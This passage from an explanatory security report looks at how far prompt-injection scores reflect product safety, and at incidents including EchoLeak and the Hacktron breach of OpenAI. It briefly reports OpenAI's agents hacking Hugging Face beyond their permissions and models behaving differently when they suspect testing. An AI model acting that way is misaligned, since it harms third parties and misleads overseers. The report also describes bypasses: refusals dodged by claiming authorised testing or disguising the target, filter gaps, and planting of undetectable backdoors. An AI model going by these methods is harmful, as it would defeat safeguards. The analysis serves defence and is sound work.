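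OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, to teach the agent to ignore injected instructions and keep to what the user wanted. It also uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

An outside attacker cannot see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI has a real advantage in finding weaknesses first. But the method fixes only the weaknesses that OpenAI's attacker finds, and the post gives no attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so it does not establish how much safer Atlas became.

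### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each training scenario had its own threat model, which specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success.

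By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also ran it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues had used. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side had, but a gap this large weakens any claim that a product is secure because people failed to break it.

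OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks, which imitates a model's own reasoning much as Ye and colleagues did, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that this training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. If so, the training is a better tradeoff than a filter like PIGuard, which nearly halved the ordinary work an agent completed.

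However, GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing. OpenAI tested on scenarios that it had kept out of training, but a model trained against GPT-Red may still resist GPT-Red's attacks better than those of an attacker who uses different methods.

### Figures in recent system cards

OpenAI added prompt-injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that rank above the user's own. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, or about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

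OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The card also contains results from Gray Swan, which used a fixed collection of attacks from its contests. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a similar comparison that Anthropic published with Opus 5. In the table, the success rate for 15 attempts is the average chance that at least one of them works. A dash means the comparison does not specify whether extra safeguards were on.

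| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Attacker adapted? | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | 1 | Yes | – | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | 1 | Yes | – | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's card | 15 | No | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's card | 15 | No | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, Anthropic's card | 15 | No | – | 20.0% |
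| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's card | 15 | No | – | 2.0% |

The figures that make Opus 5 look about four times as resistant as Astra come from different collections of attacks. OpenAI's card used 1,810 attacks. Anthropic's used 1,130 in 28 scenarios, according to the news site TechFeed. Sol's two Gray Swan results, 20.0% and 27.0%, show how much the choice of attacks can matter. Sol did worse in OpenAI's own card, so these results give no sign that Anthropic picked unusually hard attacks to make a competitor look bad.

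The improvement from Sol to Astra also depends on the test. The success rate fell 18-fold against GPT-Red but only about threefold against Gray Swan's collection. Part of the difference arises because the Gray Swan rates count success over 15 attempts, and repeated attempts narrow the gap between a weak model and a strong one. But if attempts were independent, GPT-Red's figures would still imply a 14-fold fall over 15 attempts, from 44% to 3%. A plausible explanation for the rest is that OpenAI's training prepares its models better for GPT-Red's attacks than for those that people write.

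Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. GPT-5.6 has two less capable versions, Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's indirect tests, both did slightly better than Sol, with success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. In the comparison that Schneier quotes, both did worse than Sol.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore become better at resisting instructions in a stranger's email while remaining too willing to help a dishonest user.

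### Changes since late 2025

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Eight months later, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

The two figures come from different benchmarks, so their ratio means little. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had nearly perfect scores on it, TechFeed reports, and OpenAI has retired two of its own tests for the same reason. These retirements are evidence of progress, but they also mean that a near-perfect score may reflect the age of the test more than the quality of the model.

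Newer models are not always more resistant to jailbreaks, so a builder who upgrades automatically cannot assume that every safety figure will improve. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it disclosed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests.

### Which results outsiders checked

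Gray Swan's tests are the main outside evidence on prompt injection in these cards. Gray Swan is a separate company, but it worked with the suppliers whose models it tested, and they published the results. According to TechFeed, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, helped develop the benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures. The UK institute also worked with Gray Swan to test Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, according to hugobowne's summary in *Prompt Injection Robustness*.

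The GPT-Red figures have no such check. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red away from outsiders so that criminals cannot use it, but this also prevents anyone else from repeating the tests.

A government institute named in a system card may not have checked every number in it. The UK institute's sections in OpenAI's card for Astra cover whether the model behaves as its developer intends (alignment) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. The institute also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its November release, as did the evaluation organisations METR and Frontier Design. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions this testing in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model itself, not with attacks through email.

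### From a model's score to a product's security

Suppose the shop's builder rents Opus 5 and advertises an attack success rate of 2%. That figure is an average over 28 scenarios, none of which tested the shop's assistant.

The tools a model is given can greatly change how often attacks on it succeed. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attacks failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking turned on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A builder could therefore quote the 0% figure accurately even if its own product's rate was closer to the higher ones.

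A model's instructions also affect how often it makes harmful mistakes. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 7.4% with the policy. No attacker caused these mistakes, but a shop would still lose money from them. The shop's builder writes its own instructions, which OpenAI has not tested.

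Anthropic similarly found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat service, where Anthropic supplies safety instructions, than through the connection that builders use, which comes without them. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, writes that Anthropic recommends that builders add comparable safeguards. A builder who doesn't add them is selling a less protected system than the one customers may have tried on Anthropic's website.

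The shop's data also differ from the benchmark's. Customers write some fields in the order records, so an attack can arrive through those fields as well as by email, and Sakib and colleagues found that an attack's location can greatly change its success rate. A supplier may also change a hosted model after publishing its model card.

A low attack success rate for one harm does not imply a low rate for another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Adaptive attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, although the same model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. After working on that particular attack, OpenAI reduced the success rate to 0.2% in GPT-6.2 Astra. If the shop mainly worries that strangers will learn its customers'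 addresses, its builder needs a test in which attackers try to obtain those addresses.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 were more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If suspicion makes a model more careful, as it seemed to with Fiu, its test scores will overstate how careful it is in real use.

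A product can be safer than its model if ordinary code blocks the harmful action. Of the tests OpenAI describes, the closest to what the shop needs was GPT-Red's attack on a whole product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

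The system allowed prices as low as fifty cents. If the code had set each item's minimum price at its cost, the first two attacks could not have made the machine sell at a loss, however thoroughly GPT-Red had fooled the model. The third attack would still have worked unless the code also checked who had placed the order.

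## Incidents in products and at their suppliers

Most of the tests that suppliers publish take place in simulated settings, although GPT-Red attacked a working vending machine. Incidents involve products already in use, with their real filters, accounts and suppliers, and can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. In several of the best-known cases, researchers carried out the attack and reported the flaw to the company, and no victims are known, but in other cases criminals attacked first.

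### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. The theft would happen when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email along with the employer's documents. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

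EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, a type of attack Microsoft had prepared for. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past four obstacles, each of which depended on a condition that did not hold.

| Obstacle | Condition for it to work | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for injections in incoming email | Injections read differently from messages to a colleague | An injection could pass as business correspondence |
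| Filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter recognises every way of writing a link | It missed one format |
| Need for the employee to click on the link | Nothing contacts an outside address automatically | The chat window loaded images by itself |
| Rule that blocks images from unapproved addresses | Approved addresses never pass requests on to others | One approved Microsoft service did |

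The obstacles did make the attack harder. After the researchers got past the classifier and the link filter, their attack still needed a click. Using an image removed that need, but the rule about addresses blocked the image, so they had to find an approved service that would pass the request on.

Suppose that each of the four obstacles stops nine malicious emails in ten. A builder might multiply the chances of failure and conclude that only one email in 10,000 would get through:

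0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This calculation is reasonable if the attacker sends emails at random and the obstacles fail independently. But Aim Security's researchers worked on the obstacles one at a time and then combined the solutions in a single email, which would get through far more often.

None of the four obstacles limited what Copilot could read while processing a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside material apart from internal documents, and write that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside communications in some settings. Turning on such an option keeps the malicious email out of Copilot's input, along with some relevant information.

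Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began to fix it in the spring and finished in May. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Few customers would have noticed such an attack, because the injection included an instruction not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

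*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could have done and don't measure how often anyone did it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known working attack that used prompt injection to steal data from a product in general use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher discovered in February 2024. An email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the employee had to click on the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had an attack that needed no click. This sequence fits Schneier's view that defenders can stop individual injections but not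 the whole class.

### Attacks on other agents

Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. A malicious email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and send it to an outside address. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have found no trace of the theft. There is no public evidence of victims.

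Browser agents have the same weakness. Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the web security company PortSwigger, used indirect prompt injection to control OpenAI's Atlas browser as part of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. By then, OpenAI had been training Atlas against its own automated attacker, but we can't tell from the demonstration how many attempts Heyes needed.

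Hackread reported that in May 2026 an add-on for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was secretly sending its users' refresh tokens to an outsider. A refresh token keeps a user logged in without a password, so whoever holds it may be able to take over the account. The add-on had 27,000 downloads a week, although one developer can account for many downloads. The thief did not need to fool the model, because the developers had installed the malicious code themselves.

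### The theft of Mexican government data

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Over about a month from December 2025, the hacker exploited at least 20 security flaws and took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). The hacker jailbroke Claude and used it against other people's computers, so this was not an attack on a product built on Claude.

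Claude first warned the hacker about apparent malicious intent, and it objected to a request to hide the traces of an intrusion. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing, then changed tactics when that stopped working. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* reports that the hacker sent more than 1,000 prompts. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search program 800 attempts per test case, so at least one real attacker was that persistent.

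Nearly all of the account comes from Gambit, which published it on the day it announced its public launch and $61 million in funding. Other parties have confirmed some of it. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, and said that the hacker had eventually jailbroken Claude, so the misuse of Claude is well supported. Anthropic also said that Claude kept refusing some requests after the campaign had begun.

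The evidence for the theft itself is weaker. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. The federal tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. These bodies have an obvious reason to deny a breach. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it is unclear whether those were the same breaches.

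Gambit's and OpenAI's accounts also differ. Gambit reported that the hacker turned to ChatGPT for advice when Claude had trouble, while OpenAI said that its models had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* describes a later Gambit report in which the hacker used GPT-4.1 extensively. Both companies could be right if OpenAI's models refused openly criminal requests and answered others.

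The reported scale grew as the story spread. Claims Journal described documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, the Los Angeles Times described 195 million stolen identities, and TechRadar described hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records cannot all belong to different residents.

Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, concluded that "no amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible". Herley's argument also applies to this statement, because nobody can observe what would have happened after every possible investment. If the hacker did rely on 20 particular flaws, repairing them would at least have forced the hacker to change plans.

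The case is poor evidence about whether a stranger's email can hijack the shop's assistant, but better evidence about the rest of the shop's system. A thief with a jailbroken model needs less skill than before to search for default passwords and outdated software. The shop faces this risk even if its own assistant runs on a different supplier's model.

### Hacktron and OpenAI

*Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026, less than 72 hours after finding the first flaw. They got in through a discussion forum and did not have to fool any of OpenAI's models.

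OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, another company's software, and people can sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. On 23 July the researchers began studying how Discourse handles uploaded images. It passed some types of image to libheif, an open-source library that many other products also use. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the copy of libheif that came with Discourse, and the model found that the copy lacked some security fixes. The library's developers had corrected the faulty code the year before but had not announced the correction as a security fix, which may be why Debian, the operating system in Discourse's standard installation, had not passed it on.

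The researchers still had to turn the flaw into a working attack. On 24 July Opus 4.8 wrote one that worked only if they switched off a standard protection for the computer's memory. It failed in several more sessions with the protection on. That evening Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. The researchers gave it the same problem, and within three hours it had written a working attack for one of their own computers. By the next morning it had also broken into a test copy of the forum that they had rented from Discourse. Opus 5 refused to write attacks on remote systems, but the researchers got past the refusal by disguising the target. They then used the attack on OpenAI's forum.

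The second flaw was in OpenAI's sign-in system. It let anyone who controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of its active members, without the members doing anything. One of those members was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's private code repository. The researchers had the employee's Codex submit a harmless proposed change to the repository, to prove that they could, and then stopped. Users can connect these accounts to email and Slack, so an attacker could have reached those too.

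Some reports went further than Hacktron's own account. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* states that the researchers accessed internal company code. Hacktron says they had access to the code but took care not to read any of it.

OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after the first report. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CNA (*Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*) that the company had narrowed the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens and cancelled the affected ones. Discourse received its report on a Saturday and had a fix ready on the Monday. It also began processing images in an isolated environment, so that a future flaw in that process would do less damage.

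OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In a comment that Hacktron published, OpenAI said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded the forum and that the award was only for the flaw in the sign-in system. A researcher who kept to the rules would have left the forum alone and might never have discovered that it led to employees' accounts. Bitfi's bounty had a similar gap. Companies have good reasons to exclude another firm's software, since they may have no right to invite attacks on it, but criminals will ignore the exclusion.

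### How much the new model mattered

Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, objects to headlines that credited Claude with the break-in. He points out that people chose the target and exploited the sign-in flaw, and he blames OpenAI for an outdated component and poor identity controls. Hacktron agrees that skilled human guidance remained important. The sign-in flaw allowed the researchers to get from a compromised forum into employees' accounts, and it existed regardless of which model they used.

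The models still made the work much faster. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the attack would have taken him two or three months without Claude, and might take less than a day with the models released since July. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is firmer than these guesses from one expert because the researchers tried both models on the same flaw within a day of each other, although they had learned something from the failures by the time Opus 5 arrived.

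The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers used a special version of Claude for qualified security practitioners, according to TechRadar. A criminal might not have had access to that version. CNA reports that the researchers did not use Mythos, the more capable model that Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations.

Hofer and colleagues' laboratory finding about stronger attacking models also held at OpenAI's forum. A red team that spent 24 July attacking the forum with the best model it could rent might have truthfully reported that it found a flaw but could not exploit it, and that report would have been out of date by the next morning. A builder who relies on an old test should therefore check which models the testers used as well as whether the product has changed.

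### The LiteLLM package

The shop's assistant reaches its model through a gateway library. In March 2026, attackers compromised one such library, LiteLLM. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that on 24 March someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get packages. They were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI blocked them. The malicious code searched a computer for passwords, cloud accounts and access keys, and sent them to an address that did not belong to LiteLLM. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) also lists two versions with credential-stealing code.

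How the attackers got in is less certain. LiteLLM believes they came through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the attack to the same source. Somebody had already compromised Trivy, and the attackers seem to have used credentials stolen through it to publish under LiteLLM's name.

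At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM averages nearly 90,000 downloads in forty minutes. Many of those would have been older versions or repeated downloads by automated systems, so the number of companies that lost credentials could be far smaller. Some builders may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, because other packages for building agents install it automatically.

The attack on LiteLLM put systems at risk if they fetched whichever version was newest. Builders who had specified an older version in advance were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made installation) and its cloud service. But avoiding updates is also risky, since Hacktron broke into OpenAI's forum through an outdated library. A builder can wait a few days before installing ordinary updates and install urgent security fixes sooner, but the libheif fix was not labeled urgent.

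LiteLLM removed the two versions, replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and stopped releasing new versions until it had rebuilt its publishing process. In a follow-up post, LiteLLM (2026) reported that it had found no sign of compromise in the previous 20 versions and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, had reviewed the work.

If the shop's builder had installed one of the malicious versions, the thief might have obtained the key to the hosted model and the password to the order database. The claim that the system was "unhackable" would have been false, but the bounded claim about refunds would still have held, since it covers only people whose sole access is emailing the shop.

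### An add-on in OpenClaw's library

OpenClaw, the assistant software that Irarrázaval used in his email contest, lets users add abilities by downloading "skills", which are packages of instructions that other people have written and put in a public library. In early 2026, when the software was called Moltbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested how much those skills were checked. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes his experiment.

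O'Reilly published a skill advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk. It showed anyone who used it a message that he had hacked them harmlessly. He also raised the skill's download count by 4,000 to make it look popular, because users had little else to help them judge whether a skill was safe. A criminal could have published one that stole whatever the assistant could access.

Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails provide no evidence about attacks through malicious skills, since his rules let contestants reach the assistant only by email. A model that resists every malicious email may still follow a malicious skill, because the owner installed the skill on purpose. Builders place similar trust in the models they download, which somebody may have poisoned or altered.

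O'Reilly told 404 Media that he would call the problem "manageable", not "solvable", because an agent needs access to files and accounts to be useful. He recommended giving each agent only the access it needs, to limit the damage from a compromise. Peter Steinberger, who created the software, responded quickly and began publishing fixes.

Over several days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms this. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards at the time, and it attributes the breach mainly to a research model it had not released. So an agent can exceed its permissions even when no attacker is present.

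### Combined exposure to suppliers

Suppose that the shop's builder relies on eight suppliers and that each has a 2% chance of being compromised in any one year. These figures are invented. If the suppliers are independent of one another, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Over three years it is about 38%. A builder could therefore choose eight companies with good records and still expect trouble at one of them before long.

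Suppliers are rarely independent, because they use many of the same components. Hacktron found that Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise also depended on libheif, and the researchers needed only a day or two to adapt their attack to each new company. A compromise can also spread from one supplier to another, as it apparently did from Trivy to LiteLLM.

To see the effect, suppose that each supplier's 2% consists of a 1.5% chance that attackers compromise one component which all eight share, and a 0.5% chance of a problem of its own. The chance of at least one compromise is then

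1 − 0.985 × 0.995^8 ≈ 0.05

This is a third of the earlier figure, because the suppliers now tend to fail in the same year. But the chance that all eight fail together has risen to at least 1.5%, compared with about one in 39 trillion if they failed independently. The builder chose a gateway library partly so that it could switch to another model supplier in an emergency, but switching won't help if the emergency affects both suppliers.

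The 2% figures may also leave out the risk from the shared component, since a builder who looks only at each supplier's own code will miss it. If the 1.5% comes on top of the 2%, the chance of at least one compromise rises slightly from the original figure, to about 16%.

Eight is probably an underestimate as well, since suppliers have suppliers of their own. Pedhapati told CBS News that an attacker who cannot find a flaw in OpenAI's code "can go one step down" to something OpenAI depends on. OpenAI also had to notify users after a breach at Mixpanel, a product analytics company that it has since stopped using. Hackread reports that OpenAI replaced the certificates for its Mac apps after downloading a compromised version of Axios, a programming library.

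A compromise at a supplier does not always harm the builder's customers. OpenAI, for instance, said that the Mixpanel breach did not affect users' passwords or login tokens. The 15% is the chance that the builder will have something to investigate. The chance that a customer loses money also depends on what each supplier can access, which the builder can partly limit.

### Demonstrations, attacks and frequency

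The known harm differs greatly between these cases.

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Email to an assistant | None |
| ShadowLeak | Researchers | Email to an agent | None |
| Mexican government | Criminal | Flaws in government networks | Large theft, according to Gambit; some agencies deny it |
| OpenAI accounts | Researchers | Forum software, then the sign-in system | Employees' accounts entered, no reported theft |
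| LiteLLM | Criminals | Package on a public site | Credential-stealing code sent to users |
| OpenClaw skill | Researcher | Public library of add-ons | None |
| Codex add-on | Criminal | Package on a public site | Users' login tokens stolen |

If Microsoft had advertised Copilot as unhackable, the EchoLeak demonstration would have disproved the claim even though it had no victims. It would not have disproved a claim that no customer had ever lost data.

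Counts of incidents often combine attacks with flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Open WebUI AI Interface Vulnerability Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution* (2026) classifies a flaw in Open WebUI, a program for using AI models, as an incident because it "has been exploited or is exploitable". Under that rule, a year in which researchers looked harder for flaws could appear more dangerous than one in which criminals stole more.

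Even a clean count of attacks with victims would not show how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many products were exposed or how many attacks went unnoticed. Suppose newspapers report 20 thefts through email assistants in a year. That is one theft per 100 assistants if companies were running 2,000 of them, and one per 10,000 if they were running 200,000. If companies notice only a tenth of the thefts, the true rate is ten times higher in either case. By mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot, and none of them is known to have been a victim of EchoLeak, but nobody can calculate the attack's success rate without knowing how many of them received an EchoLeak email.

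The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Researchers prefer famous targets, and security companies publicise cases that help sell their services. Gambit learned of the Mexican campaign because it came across the hacker's publicly accessible conversations with Claude. A more careful hacker might have left nothing for Gambit to find. These cases therefore cannot show whether builders should worry more about malicious emails or about their suppliers, even though many of the attacks in the table did not involve prompt injection.

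Anthropic (2026) writes in a threat report that sophisticated and persistent groups of attackers continuously test its safeguards. The value of a builder's statement that none of its own customers has ever reported a breach depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. While testing the libheif flaw at other companies, Hacktron's researchers sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the programs that processed them, and Shopify is the only company they know of that detected the activity. The builder of the shop's assistant could check its own monitoring by having a red team break into a test copy without warning the staff who monitor it. If the staff miss the intrusion, the lack of reported breaches is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

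## Tests of the supplied model for hidden flaws and changes

A builder can monitor its own servers for intruders, but with a hosted model it sees only the text it sends and receives and the name of a version. It cannot see the model's parameters, its training data or the software that runs it. That software may add filters and instructions, or store the parameters less precisely to save money (quantisation). This makes it hard to tell whether somebody planted a flaw in the model before the builder rented it, or whether the model has changed since the builder tested it.

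### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. Suppliers train their models on text from the public web, so an outsider may be able to plant a backdoor by publishing documents that a supplier later collects. Security researchers call this poisoning. They used to assume that the attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

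In October 2025 a group from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and generally gave larger models proportionally more clean text. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

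The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size. The models wrote gibberish when the phrase appeared and normal text otherwise, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

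Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive suppliers' later safety training. In its own account, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more damaging behaviours, such as ignoring safeguards. It also thinks that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into a supplier's data, not writing enough of them. The experiment is good evidence that a large dataset does not dilute poison, but it is not evidence that any commercial model contains a backdoor.

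A builder is unlikely to find such a backdoor by trying inputs. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a builder sending a million test emails a day would need over 300,000 years to try every combination.

### Goldwasser's theorems

A supplier, or somebody working for one, could plant a backdoor more directly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier that will also approve any application with a few insignificant digits altered in the right way. The company can then charge applicants for making those alterations.

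The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a similar input x′ for which the answer is reversed:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

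The first theorem covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It states that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), every training procedure for a classifier has a backdoored counterpart that these testers cannot detect. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which then gives whatever answer the trainer wants on any input that contains a valid signature and answers as before on all others. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input where the altered classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several such inputs cannot make a new one.

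The second theorem shows that a backdoor can escape detection by any efficient algorithm, even when testers have the complete classifier and its training data. The trainer follows the training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The theorem applies to one method, Random Fourier Features, which produces a small network with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Anyone who sees one triggered input can make more.

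Both theorems are about models that choose between two answers, whereas language models write text, and the second theorem covers a much simpler kind of network. But the first depends only on what the tester can observe, and the shop's builder can observe no more of its hosted model than the bank could by submitting applications. The theorems show that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor from its customers, not that any supplier has done so. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk.

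"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" examines defences that do not require detecting a backdoor. A supplier could prove mathematically that it carried out the training as agreed, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used, and producing it takes much more computation than the training itself. A customer could train the classifier a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but the paper proves that a dishonest trainer can build any network so that the standard method of further training leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to the input works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's alteration, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger alteration.

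### Recovering a trigger from examples

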